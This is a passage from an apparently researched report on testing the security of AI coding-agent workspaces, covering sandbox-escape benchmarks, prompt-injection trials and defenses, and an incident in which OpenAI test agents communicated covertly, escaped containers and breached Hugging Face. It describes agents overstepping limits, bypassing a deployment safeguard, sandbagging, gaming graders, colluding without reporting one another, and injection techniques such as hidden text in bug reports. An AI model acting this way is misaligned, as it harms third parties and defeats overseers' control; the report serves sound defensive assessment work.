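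The strongest defenses did better in tests by Irregular, an outside security company. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges, compared with 34 for Sol, but it did not defeat any fully hardened target or solve any of the seven hardest challenges. In the August Trail of Bits trial, Firecracker also held, while an ordinary virtual machine did not. These results support using stronger boundaries but do not show how long those boundaries will last, because Sol had defeated only one Sandbox Bench target and the next model defeated ten.

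### How few studies measure breakout

Most of this evidence comes from a few organisations. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey from July, classified 39 papers on the security of the environment where agents run code. Six were benchmarks of escapes and other attacks, and Rashidi describes only one of these, SandboxEscapeBench, as measuring breakouts from containers. Others cover related questions, such as whether agents will run code known to be risky (RedCode) and whether a test environment leaks data or allows unwanted network access (SandboxEval). Rashidi's search was not exhaustive, and Sandbox Bench and the Trail of Bits trial came later.

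Developers publish many other scores from tests of cyber skills. For example, Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 match or exceed the earlier Mythos 5 on such tests. These scores suggest how capable an attacker the agent could be, but they don't measure whether a particular workspace would contain it.

The survey also found that researchers seldom compare defenses. None of the five papers on isolation and six on access control compared the two approaches on a shared benchmark. Most designers tested their systems only against attacks they had written. Real configurations can be far weaker than such tests suggest. One study in the survey took 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from public code repositories and had a language model look for ways around them. Between 69% and 98.6% of the lists failed, depending on the type of bypass. An assessor should therefore test the settings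 the firm uses, even if the product has good published results.

### What zero breakouts prove

Suppose an assessor lets agents attack the firm's workspace and none gets out. How much this proves depends first on the number of runs. If each run has a probability p of a breakout, and the runs are independent, the probability of seeing no breakouts in n runs is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

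p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true rate were any higher, a result of zero would occur less than 5% of the time.

| Runs without a breakout | 95% upper bound on the rate | Expected breakouts in 10,000 further runs at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | About 4,500 |
| 90 | 3.3% | About 330 |
| 500 | 0.6% | About 60 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | About 10 |

For more than a few dozen runs, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same bound. Marchand and colleagues use a slightly different formula, which gives 43% for zero successes in five runs.

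The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but five runs can easily miss a weakness. Mythos Preview solved one level-4 scenario in one of five attempts. If its true success rate on that scenario is 20%, another five attempts would all fail about a third of the time.

The assessor also has to compare the bound with how much the firm will use the workspace. If each of the ten agents finishes 20 tickets a day, the firm has 1,400 runs a week. With a breakout rate of 0.1% per run, the chance of at least one breakout a week would be about 75%. To show with 95% confidence that the weekly chance is below 1%, the assessor would need about 420,000 runs without a breakout. At a dollar each, these would cost $420,000, and runs that cheap would be much shorter than the attacks that Astra needed 12 hours or more to develop. Claims of very low rates therefore need other evidence as well, such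 as a proof that rules out a route altogether.

Pooling different tests can also hide a weakness. Ninety runs might consist of five attempts at each of 18 configurations, as in SandboxEscapeBench. Zero breakouts would then limit the average rate to 3.3%. But an agent could still escape from one configuration 45% of the time and never from the other 17, because the average would be only 2.5%. If the firm's workspace resembles the weak configuration, its risk could be far higher than the average.

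### Planted flaws, limited effort and shared findings

The formula assumes that the test runs resemble the runs to come. Several features of breakout experiments make this doubtful.

SandboxEscapeBench plants a flaw in each scenario, so a breakout there shows that an agent can use the flaw if it exists. It does not show that a well-maintained workspace contains one. An agent that fails on every planted flaw could also still find an unknown one elsewhere. A certificate needs to describe the workspace, which the benchmark does not measure. An assessor can address this by first checking that the test agents can find planted flaws, then letting them attack the real configuration. If Haiku 4.5 fails to escape from the firm's workspace, that is little evidence that the workspace is secure, because the model also failed in all 35 of its runs at difficulty 3. A failure by a model that has already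 solved the planted scenarios is much better evidence.

The test agents may also have less time and help than real ones. The agents in SandboxEscapeBench worked alone, with a simple harness and no web search tool. The firm's agents will work for a week. Even 3,000 ten-minute runs without an escape would not put a bound on what an agent could do in several days, because they test only what it can do in ten minutes. Similarly, a run that crashes shows only that the agent had not escaped by then.

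The assessor also has to test agents together if they can share their findings, because the rate for one agent then greatly understates how many will escape. Suppose each of the ten agents has a 3.3% chance of finding a way out. The chance that at least one finds it is about 28%. The other nine probably remain confined if the agents work separately, but the first discovery may let all ten out if they can leave each other messages on the package mirror.

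OpenAI has begun to test whether agents look for each other. In a sample of runs on difficult hacking tasks, 43% of Sol's reasoning traces included speculation about other agents and how to contact them, compared with under 4% of Astra's. In another experiment, agents doing a browsing task could reach a simulated message board that contained instructions to misbehave, for example by disclosing private information. Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged with it in 27% and never followed the instructions. OpenAI designed the scenario to provoke such behaviour, so these rates do not apply to ordinary work. The tests did not cover agents that work for the same user in the same harness, which is closer to the firm's situation.

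### Whether an agent tries to break out

An agent may score low on a breakout test because it declines to try, even if it is able to escape. GPT-5.2 escaped in only 27% of its SandboxEscapeBench runs, while the older GPT-5 escaped in 49%. In 92% of its failures, GPT-5.2 gave up before using up its budget, often because it had no proof that the escape was authorised. An assessor who treated its score as the limit of its ability would underestimate what it could do for someone who overcame its objections.

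Tests of inclination examine whether an agent chooses to break out. OpenAI took extremely difficult problems from a hacking benchmark and planted an easier way to get the answer, which required attacking the surrounding test infrastructure. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol made a serious attack on that infrastructure in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, even though it solved the assigned problem in only 1.3% of runs. OpenAI cautions that the test covered only two planted services and does not show that Astra would respect every boundary.

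AISI simulated difficult hacking tests in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%), for example by trying to get malicious code into open-source projects. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%). At that rate, an assessor who tried only 100 runs would have about a two-thirds chance of seeing no attack. Astra usually asked for permission before certain actions, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies.

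Rashidi describes a similar effect in everyday coding. In a study of about 7,500 runs, Claude Code took unrequested actions in 0% of cases when the prompt stated what it was authorised to do, and in up to 17.1% when the prompt didn't. An agent could therefore look much safer in a test with carefully written instructions than it would be when working from hastily written tickets. The assessor should take prompts from the firm's real work, including vague ones.

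Serious overreach in ordinary work seems to be much rarer, but it still appears in large tests. OpenAI had Astra continue 54,218 past tasks from its own staff, with another model simulating the tools. A monitor flagged 34 results, about 1 in 1,600, as serious misbehaviour. In one, a safeguard allowed only the main branch of the code into production, and Astra added an exception to the deployment script and then tried to deploy an unreviewed branch. This is very close to what the firm with ten agents wants to prevent, and a test of a few hundred tasks would probably have missed it.

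The most important of these measurements depends on the threat model. A low inclination to break out reduces the number of accidents, as long as the model and its instructions stay the same. It gives much less protection against an outsider who redirects the agent with planted text, because the agent then applies its skills to the outsider's goal. A workspace certificate that covers such attacks should rely on tests in which agents try as hard as they can to escape.

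### Agents that recognise a test

Tests of an agent's inclination to misbehave are harder to interpret when the agent suspects it is being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, evaluated Astra before its release. At maximum reasoning effort, 50.6% of Astra's runs contained reasoning about being in an evaluation. Given this awareness and the short testing time, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

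An agent that suspects it is being tested can bias the results in either direction. It may behave well because it expects somebody to be watching, or attack a target because it believes the target is fake. In AISI's simulation, Astra often considered that the environment might not be real and sometimes spotted inaccuracies in it. AISI does not yet know how much this affected the attacks. If Astra attacks only what it correctly recognises as simulated, the 12% would overstate the danger. But models from other developers have wrongly called real systems simulated before attacking them. InfoQ (2026) reports that, in one real incident during testing, an Anthropic prototype worked out that a cloud account had nothing to do with the exercise and stopped its attack.

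Telling the agent to escape avoids part of this problem, because it no longer has to guess what the tester wants. It could still fail deliberately. OpenAI found that Astra could underperform in evaluations without the monitors noticing, though largely in tests that instructed it to do so. Planted flaws offer a partial check. If a new model fails on easy ones that its predecessor exploited every time, the assessor should find out why before counting its failures as evidence that the workspace is secure. This would have applied to GPT-5.2, which escaped in only 73% of its runs at level 2, where GPT-5 had escaped every time. The check would not detect a model that holds back only on the hard scenarios.

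## Experiments on attacks from outside the workspace

An agent that isn't inclined to break out can still do serious damage if an outsider takes control of it. Tests of this danger must include the systems around the agent, because those systems determine who can reach it and what it can do for them.

### Routes into the workspace

| Route | Example for the firm with ten agents | What the outsider needs |
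|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions | A customer hides a request to the agent in a ticket | Permission to write something that an agent reads |
| Malicious repositories and packages | An agent installs a library that contains harmful code | A place in a public source that the mirror copies |
| Compromised tools | A tool server returns instructions along with its results | Control of the server, or of a "skill", a bundle of instructions and scripts that agents load |
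| Stolen credentials | Somebody uses an agent's repository key from another machine | A copy of the key |
| Other customers on the same platform | Another customer reads files that the firm's agents left behind | An ordinary account and weak separation between customers |

Unlike familiar computing problems such as malicious code, stolen keys and weak separation, planted instructions can work without a fault in the surrounding software. This is because agents generally combine the developer's instructions and outside data into one input without clearly separating them, according to *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models.

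Suppose a customer plants a request in a ticket, asking an agent to quote a private file in its answer. If the agent obeys, it reads the file and posts the answer using permissions the firm gave it for its work. The virtual machine, the repository and the ticket system all behave as configured, and the execution record shows a valid credential at each step. The customer has used the agent's permissions without crossing a boundary or stealing a key, so a credential proxy would not help.

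### Penetration tests of two agent systems

In a penetration test, people attack a system with its owner's permission and look for any way in. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) describe two such tests that their team at IBM Research ran in 2025 on proprietary agent products.

One product was an assistant that read bug reports on the code-hosting site GitHub and proposed fixes. Anyone who could open a bug report could try to attack it, but the assistant started work only after the repository's owner had tagged the report. The testers put instructions in parts of the text that GitHub does not display, so the owner would see an ordinary report and tag it. They could also influence the proposed fix by including false error messages, because the assistant tended to give these more weight than the actual code. When an attack failed,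 the assistant's public reply gave enough detail for an attacker to improve the next attempt. An attacker could practise this way on their own repository before attacking someone else's.

The testers also used the assistant to break into the servers behind it. The developers had limited the assistant to a list of approved commands, but some of these had little-known functions that could start other programs. The testers used these functions to take control of the container, which could connect to outside machines and reach stored copies of other repositories that used the assistant. The monitoring system did not flag any of this because the activity came from a trusted internal service rather than an outside address.

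The other product let customers design agents on a shared platform. One feature ran customers' own code as a tool, and its debugging page ran that code without involving the model, so a more resistant model would not have helped. When the testers asked an agent for code that would give them remote control, the model identified it as potentially unsafe but ran it anyway. The container had no limits on outgoing connections and held details of internal services. Data also persisted between sessions, so one customer might find another's files.

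These results show how several modest weaknesses can combine into a serious one. A test of the model alone would have missed the approved commands, the open network and the leftover files. The developers of the GitHub assistant treated the owner's tag as consent to anything the agent did next, although the owner could not see all the text the agent would read. The firm with ten agents has a similar arrangement with its tickets, so its assessor should check that staff can see exactly the same text as the agents.

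Because two products cannot show how common such flaws are, Eykholt and colleagues also reviewed the February 2026 design of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant with many more built-in defenses. Its main session still ran outside any sandbox by default, so a hijacked agent could in theory change its own settings and turn protections off. OpenClaw's developers had also reported formal verification of several components, but the repository with the details was no longer available, so an assessor could not give that verification any weight.

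### AgentS4D: following an attack through a run

A benchmark gives every system the same attacks so that an assessor can compare the systems, whereas penetration testers follow whichever path looks promising. Zhou, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTS4D*, built 328 cases from 76 office tasks. Each case introduces one risk by one of six routes: the user's own message, an uploaded file, a web page, a skill, the agent's stored memory or a tool server. They ran every case once on each of the 20 combinations of four harnesses and five models, for a total of 6,560 runs.

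Before the runs, the researchers defined what would count as unsafe in each case, such as disclosing a protected value. Afterwards, one program checked whether the agent had finished its task, and another checked whether it had done anything unsafe. The agent did something unsafe in 4,461 runs (68.0%), and in 4,344 of those it also completed the task. A firm that judged its agents only by whether they fixed the bug would miss nearly all of the unsafe runs.

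Results depended on the combination of harness and model. The unsafe rate ranged from 58% to 94%, excluding inconclusive runs and safe runs where the agent may never have encountered the planted content. No harness was the safest with all five models.

The unsafe rate also depended on the route by which hidden instructions reached the agent. It was 99% when they were in skills and 47% when they came from a tool server. Differences between the tasks could explain some of this gap, but when Zhou and colleagues compared closely matched cases, the rates for different routes still differed by 41 percentage points on average. An assessor who tests planted text only in tickets therefore learns little about attacks through the package mirror.

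Zhou and colleagues also sorted the evidence from unsafe runs into seven stages: reading input, judging its source and authority, planning, using tools, contacting outside services, changing stored data and delivering the result. About 98% of unsafe runs left evidence at two or more stages. In 818 unsafe runs, the delivered result contained no evidence of the problem, and 810 of these runs completed the task. An execution record that keeps only the final answer would not show what went wrong in these 818 runs. A program assigned the stages by rule, without blind checks by people, so the exact counts for each stage are less reliable than the overall unsafe rate.

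The 68% does not estimate how often outsiders would succeed against a real firm. Some cases put the risk in the user's own message, and a prohibited attempt counted as unsafe even if it achieved nothing. Software answered the harnesses' permission prompts, and the researchers added no defenses. In one respect, though, the test was too easy on the agents, because the attacker could not revise the attack text after seeing how the agent reacted.

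### Trials by official testers

AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark from ETH Zurich, helped establish this kind of test. Agents use simulated tools for jobs such as banking and email, and the data they read contains planted instructions. In January 2025, CAISI used it to test a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that was among the most resistant models at the time. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases. CAISI and the UK's AISI then developed attacks for that model, and the best one succeeded in 81% of cases, on tasks that the testers had not used during development.

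CAISI also tried each of five harmful goals 25 times, which raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 attempts would almost always succeed, so some of the attacks must have been much harder than others. CAISI recommends reporting each goal separately, because a rare success at stealing a user's files can matter more than frequent success at sending a harmless email.

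*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a much larger trial, a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran in late 2025 with AISI, CAISI and several model developers. Its 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and hide this from the user in its final answer. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in 3.2% of attempts. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants succeeded at least once against every model, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

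Only 0.5% of the roughly 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 succeeded, but those successes covered 13 of its 37 scenarios. Successes against each model also grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. If a customer sent the firm 100 malicious tickets, each with an independent 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one would work would be about 39%.

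Dziemian and colleagues also reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44–81% of the time, depending on the model, but Opus rarely succumbed to attacks that had worked on the weakest models. One template, with small changes, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. An assessor can therefore make a fixed test much more demanding by collecting attacks that have succeeded against the most resistant models.

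Participants had some advantages over real attackers, since they could see the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. This bound holds for attackers of similar skill, but a better attacker could exceed it.

The competition's organisers expected the results to become outdated quickly and planned to repeat it regularly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds up to August 2026. *Security challenges in AI agent deployment*, by Zou, Lin and colleagues, reports that an earlier Gray Swan competition collected 1.8 million attacks on 22 agents, of which more than 60,000 succeeded. By autumn 2026, fewer than 1% of the attacks carried over from the competition succeeded against recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

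### Why a defense can pass a fixed test and fail an adaptive one

In a fixed test, the attacker chooses the planted text before seeing the defense, whereas in an adaptive test the attacker revises the text after seeing how the defense responds. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) identifies two reasons why defenses do worse in adaptive tests. Many defenses judge whether text looks malicious instead of checking whether the agent's next action serves the user's task. Others rely on training examples that cover too few kinds of attack. In both cases, an attacker can keep rewording a request until it no longer resembles the attacks the defense recognizes. PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, three of the defenses with the best results on fixed tests, let through few fixed attacks but up to 50% of adaptive ones.

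*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports attacks on 12 published defenses. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although the developers of most had reported attack success rates near zero.

A low attack success rate on a fixed test may not be due to the defense. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a fixed attack succeeded in only 0.3% of cases against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no added defense, so any product tested with that model would have appeared effective. The assessor needs to run the same attacks with the defense switched off for comparison.

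The strongest recent test comes from Google DeepMind. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), 16 AI agents worked together on each attack, sharing notes and their best attempts. They had up to 320 tries in each of 100 scenarios to make the target model call a harmless tool unrelated to its task. A harmful goal could hide the model's willingness to obey instructions from the wrong source, because the model might refuse after recognising the harm.

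Gemini 4 Argon was by far the most resistant of the seven models tested. It held out in 87 of the 100 scenarios after 150 tries and in 66 after the full budget. The others held out in between 1 and 10. When weaker Gemini models directed the attack, Argon held out in all 100 scenarios for 150 tries. An assessor using one of those attackers would have seen no successful attacks, and the usual statistical bound for zero successes would not have covered a stronger attacker.

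| Test | Success of fixed or weaker attacks | Success of adaptive or stronger attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11% | 81% |
| *The Attacker Moves Second*, 12 defenses | Near zero for most | Above 90% for most |
| Kurakin and colleagues, Gemini 4 Argon | 0% after 150 tries | 13% after 150 tries, 34% after up to 320 |

Attackers can also use what they learn from one target against the next. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, the strongest attacker, starting with no stored strategies, had still not broken 35 scenarios after 150 tries. When it could save successful strategies and reuse them in later scenarios, only 5 remained unbroken. A test that resets the attacker after every scenario could understate the danger from someone who attacks many firms.

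Kurakin and colleagues switched off Google's defenses outside the model, so these are not success rates for finished products. In a smaller comparison, they left those defenses on and used scenarios from AgentDojo. A version of their attacker with 25 tries succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash, while an older public attack tool succeeded in 2.

An adaptive attacker needs feedback, and the firm can limit how much it gives. Customers can see from the agents' answers which wording had an effect. If the firm answered tickets with fixed statuses, which would limit leaks of private code, customers would also learn much less from each attempt. Hiding the model's reasoning helps too. One of the weaker attackers beat Argon in 8 scenarios when it could read the reasoning, and in none when it could not.

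An adaptive test can also fail because the attacker gets no signal about which attempts are better. This happened to an automated attacker in *RAISED* (2026). The paper does not count the result as a success for its defense, since "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness". An assessor should first confirm that the attacker can beat an undefended version of the workspace.

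Controls outside the model may resist attacks better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 adaptive attacks on nine defense configurations. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary application code checked each answer before the user saw it and let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This is encouraging, but a known secret is easier to find in an answer than an arbitrary piece of private source code.

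### Authenticated Workflows: a system-level defense

In *Authenticated Workflows*, Rajagopalan and Rao (2026) propose checks outside the model for every operation an agent requests. Each request carries a cryptographic signature that identifies its sender. Before a tool runs, a separate checker verifies the signature and compares the request with the organisation's policy. Like a reference monitor, the checker will deny access to a forbidden file even if a hijacked agent requests it.

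Rajagopalan and Rao report that the system blocked every attack in 174 test cases and refused no legitimate request. The cases repeat only 11 attack patterns, in 18 variants, with different agent frameworks and settings. Repeating an attack in another framework is a useful compatibility check but adds little evidence about new attacks. The researchers also tested imitations of two well-known attacks on real products. One used planted text to instruct an agent to steal credentials, and the policy already denied access to credential files.

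The tests show that the checkers enforce the rules given to them, but the tests do not include an adaptive attacker who searches for harmful actions that the rules permit. The system's security proofs assume that nobody can bypass the checkers or corrupt the central store of policies. The organisation has to supply the policies, and a missing policy imposes no restrictions.

In the firm's case, a signature would prove which agent answered a ticket, and the policy would confirm that the agent was allowed to answer it. An answer containing private code would pass both checks unless another rule examined its contents. Before relying on the 174 results, an assessor would need to test the firm's own policies against attackers who know what those policies allow.

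### Controlled Autonomy and simulated isolation

Ali, Mavroeidis and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI*, tested a similar design in which the agent only proposes actions and an outside system decides whether to allow them. They generated 2,000 artificial requests, of which 1,093 were attacks, and compared six configurations:

| Configuration | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|
| Access rules based on the user's role | 737 (67.4%) |
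| The same, with separation between customers | 790 (72.3%) |
| External policy and risk score | 815 (74.6%) |
| External policy, with credential checks | 823 (75.3%) |
| External policy, with attestation and simulated isolation | 823 (75.3%) |
| All of these controls | 823 (75.3%) |

With the isolation step added, eight more attacks failed than with the external policy alone, because a separate check found false attestation reports. These reports were software imitations of the hardware kind. The isolation step only reformatted and hashed each request inside the same program, without creating any barrier.

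Ali and colleagues state this repeatedly and warn readers not to treat the result as evidence about real isolation. The numbers could still appear in a product brochure or a certificate's annex without that warning. For each control, an assessor should ask whether the real component ran during the test and whether any attack would have succeeded without it.

The experiment did not include a live model either. Prompt injection counted as successful in 46.6% of the artificial cases because those requests broke no rule, so the figure does not measure how often a real agent would obey planted text. For a test on AgentDojo, the researchers fed the attacker's expected tool calls directly into their gateway, which blocked 523 of 588 harmful goals (88.9%). They could not judge another 361 combinations of task and attack, mostly because AgentDojo lists no expected calls for them. The test therefore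 demonstrated blocking in 55% of all 949 combinations. A live agent might also try another route after a refusal.

Most of the misses involved harmful content sent to a permitted destination, such as a phishing link for a colleague. Stricter settings could block more attacks, but in the artificial test, the strictest setting stopped 99.9% of attacks and also refused 90% of legitimate requests. A requirement for blocking attacks should therefore come with a limit on wrongful refusals.

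Untested components can also affect results in less visible ways. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) estimated the success of ten attacks against one set of defenses at 86.5% under one assumption about a detector that nobody had measured, and at 99.8% under another.

### What each kind of result tells an assessor

A success rate is most useful for comparing two systems under the same attack. For example, in *I-HITL* (2026), an attack that stole credentials worked at least once against seven of ten models, but never against the Claude models tested. This result could help the firm choose a model, but not estimate how often a theft would occur in its own workspace, where the permissions and attackers are different. A certificate should report how many harmful goals an attacker completed, within a stated number of tries, after all the workspace's controls had taken effect.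 The assessor should also state which model directed the attack and what feedback it received.

A penetration test that finds nothing may only have been short or narrow, so the report should list the routes the testers tried, the access they had and the time they spent. A successful attack usually shows the firm what to repair. After the repairs, the testers should repeat the attack and look for variations of it.

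Bug reports come from outsiders who choose what to examine, often for a reward. OpenAI now pays up to nearly $172,000 for exceptional critical flaws (Ticong, 2026, *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*). Gray Swan has relaunched its contest for attacks on agents with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Such rewards attract skilled people who can find flaws that a planned test doesn't cover, but the number of reports depends on the reward as well as the product's security.

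The count can also mislead because many reports may describe the same weakness, so an assessor should group them by cause before counting. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (2026) warns that a large collection of successful attacks may be one attack repeated, and reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack.

The absence of reported successful attacks is only weak evidence that a workspace is secure. After about 6,000 attempts failed in a public challenge, the software developer Willison (2026) still advised against using agents where a prompt injection could cause irreversible damage, because someone with a better method might succeed. The firm's private workspace would attract far fewer attempts, because outsiders have no permission to attack it. The assessor would learn more from public reports about the harness, hypervisor and other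 components the workspace uses, and from how long the firm took to install each fix.

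## What surveys and incidents show about workspaces in use

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers set up a workspace in order to attack it. Surveys and incident reports cover workspaces that people built for other purposes, so they are better evidence of which protections developers install and how those protections fail in practice.

### Isolation and records in 70 agent projects

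*Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (Hu, 2026) covers 70 public agent projects, from teaching examples to industrial systems. Hu fixed the list on 23 March 2026. The source code was open for 67 projects, and for the other three Hu relied on public technical material, including a leaked copy of Claude Code's source. AI agents searched each project for relevant code, and human researchers checked the results before classifying them. In a further check of 15 projects, reviewers agreed on 94% of the entries before discussing the rest.

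| Feature | What the project provides | Share of projects |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | None; commands run directly on the host | 17% |
| Isolation | A separate process with basic limits | 45% |
| Isolation | A container | 31% |
| Isolation | A WebAssembly sandbox, which grants a program only specified functions | 7% |
| Records of security events | None | 40% |
| Records of security events | Simple text logs | 35% |
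| Records of security events | Structured records of who did what and when | 20% |
| Records of security events | Tamper-evident records | 5% |

The first two rows add up to 62%, so most projects offered less separation than a container. The best models in SandboxEscapeBench could already escape from badly configured containers every time. The 5% figure for tamper-evident records represents only three or four of the 70 projects. Dai and colleagues' experiments showed that even these records may contain false entries written by the harness.

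In 49 of the 70 projects, an agent could start or work with other agents, which makes its permissions much harder to analyse. Several projects seemed from their documentation to allow unlimited chains of agents, but their code limited these chains. A product can also be less restricted than its label suggests. Hu classed the safety features of OpenClaw as "Enterprise", but Eykholt and colleagues found that its main session ran outside any sandbox by default.

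The shares describe what projects offer, which may differ from what firms use. A firm can run a harness with no isolation inside its own microVM, or switch off the container that another harness provides. The shares also count every project equally, however many users it has. An assessor should disregard Hu's separate figures on which features occur together, because they are inconsistent with the shares in the table.

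### What OpenAI meant to isolate

The best-documented breakout happened at OpenAI, which had tried to isolate its agents. In July 2026, the company was testing a new research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent receives a known flaw in a program and must turn it into a working attack, which it proves by retrieving a hidden code. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards against hacking to measure what the models could do.

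OpenAI describes the intended isolation in its technical report on the incident, published in August 2026. Each run had its own container, and the agents in this test had no direct connection to the internet. They could download software libraries from JFrog's Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI ran inside its own network. The service fetched public packages for them. Until early July, many agents used the same credential to access it.

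The firm with ten agents has almost the same arrangement in its package mirror. Counting one channel in each direction between every pair of agents, the firm's agents have 90 channels, while the roughly 1,200 agents that eventually communicated through OpenAI's service had about 1.4 million.

Many ExploitGym tasks were probably impossible. According to METR, the benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs cannot be attacked through the assigned flaw. In OpenAI's tests, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. That this share is below the estimate may mean that some agents got credit for answers they reached by another route.

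The 198 tasks that no model had solved made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. Agents were also more likely to join the discussion when they had more time to reason. For the firm, the equivalent would be a ticket that an agent can't fix with its permissions. A test using only solvable tickets and short runs could easily miss this behaviour.

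### Warnings before the attack

The agents had been communicating for about two months before the attack. OpenAI's chronology includes several points at which somebody noticed part of the problem:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Left notes for each other on the package service | Its report describes no response at the time |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through a flaw in the service | An internal team observed messages and forbidden internet access around this time, but the activity continued |
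| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights on the service and scanned the internal network | An alarm went off; on-call staff traced it to ExploitGym but advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Staff found the intrusion, rebuilt the service and removed the shared credential |
| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | Tests had resumed on 7 July |

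The agents left the notes in May without exploiting a flaw, using a credential OpenAI had given them for the package service. The credential unintentionally allowed them to leave files there. An assessor could have found this capability by listing which agents could write to the service and which could read from it.

The alarm on 27 June worked, and the staff who investigated it identified the message board but did not treat it as a reason to stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as having both missed warning signs and failed to act on them. When the service failed a week later, the managers in charge of incident response still did not recognise the significance of the agents' communication. An assessor who checked only whether the workspace raised alarms would have given the workspace credit for the 27 June alarm.

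The repair of 6 July removed the old messages and closed the known routes. But OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when agents could use the message board, and its agents soon found a different way to leave messages on the rebuilt service. Both the workspace and the agents had changed since May, so retesting only the repaired flaws would not have revealed the new method.

### How the agents reached Hugging Face

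On 9 July, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine that hosted its container. It then tried to connect directly to the internet, but OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection. The agent instead reached the internet by exploiting the package service, the one exception those controls allowed.

Agents found login credentials online that users of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had accidentally exposed. They combined these with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran commands on 41 of its production servers and copied four private code repositories, according to OpenAI. In under 13 hours, they went from access to one server to administrator-level access in several parts of the infrastructure.

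METR found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board, where they had left more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before it began, more than 90% joined in. Many recognised in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task. METR's search found between three and six agents that considered telling a human about other agents' misconduct, and none that did, so the firm should not expect one of its ten agents to report the others.

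The agents' purpose is less clear. Fortune (2026) initially reported that they were looking for the benchmark's answers in Hugging Face's datasets. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scoring worked. Within hours of setting up the board, they had found a way to calculate the hidden codes, but they did not rely on it because they believed a grader would read their transcripts and reject codes obtained that way. They attacked another company to get around this check, which OpenAI did not actually use. Reports of an agent's aims are therefore a poor basis for predicting how far it will go.

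The agents also achieved more together than separate tests would have predicted. They divided up the work, shared tools and passed on notes when a run was about to end. Some risked failing their own task to get information for the others. METR judged that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even with much more time. Testing one agent for longer is therefore no substitute for testing agents together.

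iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face* concludes that "Containers don't contain", because of flaws in the kernel. The incident supports this, but stronger isolation alone would not have closed the message board, which ran through the package service. OpenAI has since removed the service from this research environment and required microVMs there.

### How long detection took

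Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. It cut off access on 13 July and announced the incident on 16 July. It reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but did not at first know which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, asking whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

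On 19 July, more than 11 days after OpenAI's agents had regained internet access, a monitoring tool detected unusual activity in OpenAI's infrastructure. The agents had begun to break into other parts of it, using a recently published kernel flaw among other methods. This alert, not the intrusion at Hugging Face, led OpenAI to its own agents. Without the second intrusion, discovery might have taken longer.

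OpenAI and Hugging Face had each recorded part of the incident, and they connected the parts by comparing the credentials and addresses in their records. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them and said the address of OpenAI's package service appeared in its own investigation. Such a match would be much harder if an execution record omitted the outside address or the credential used.

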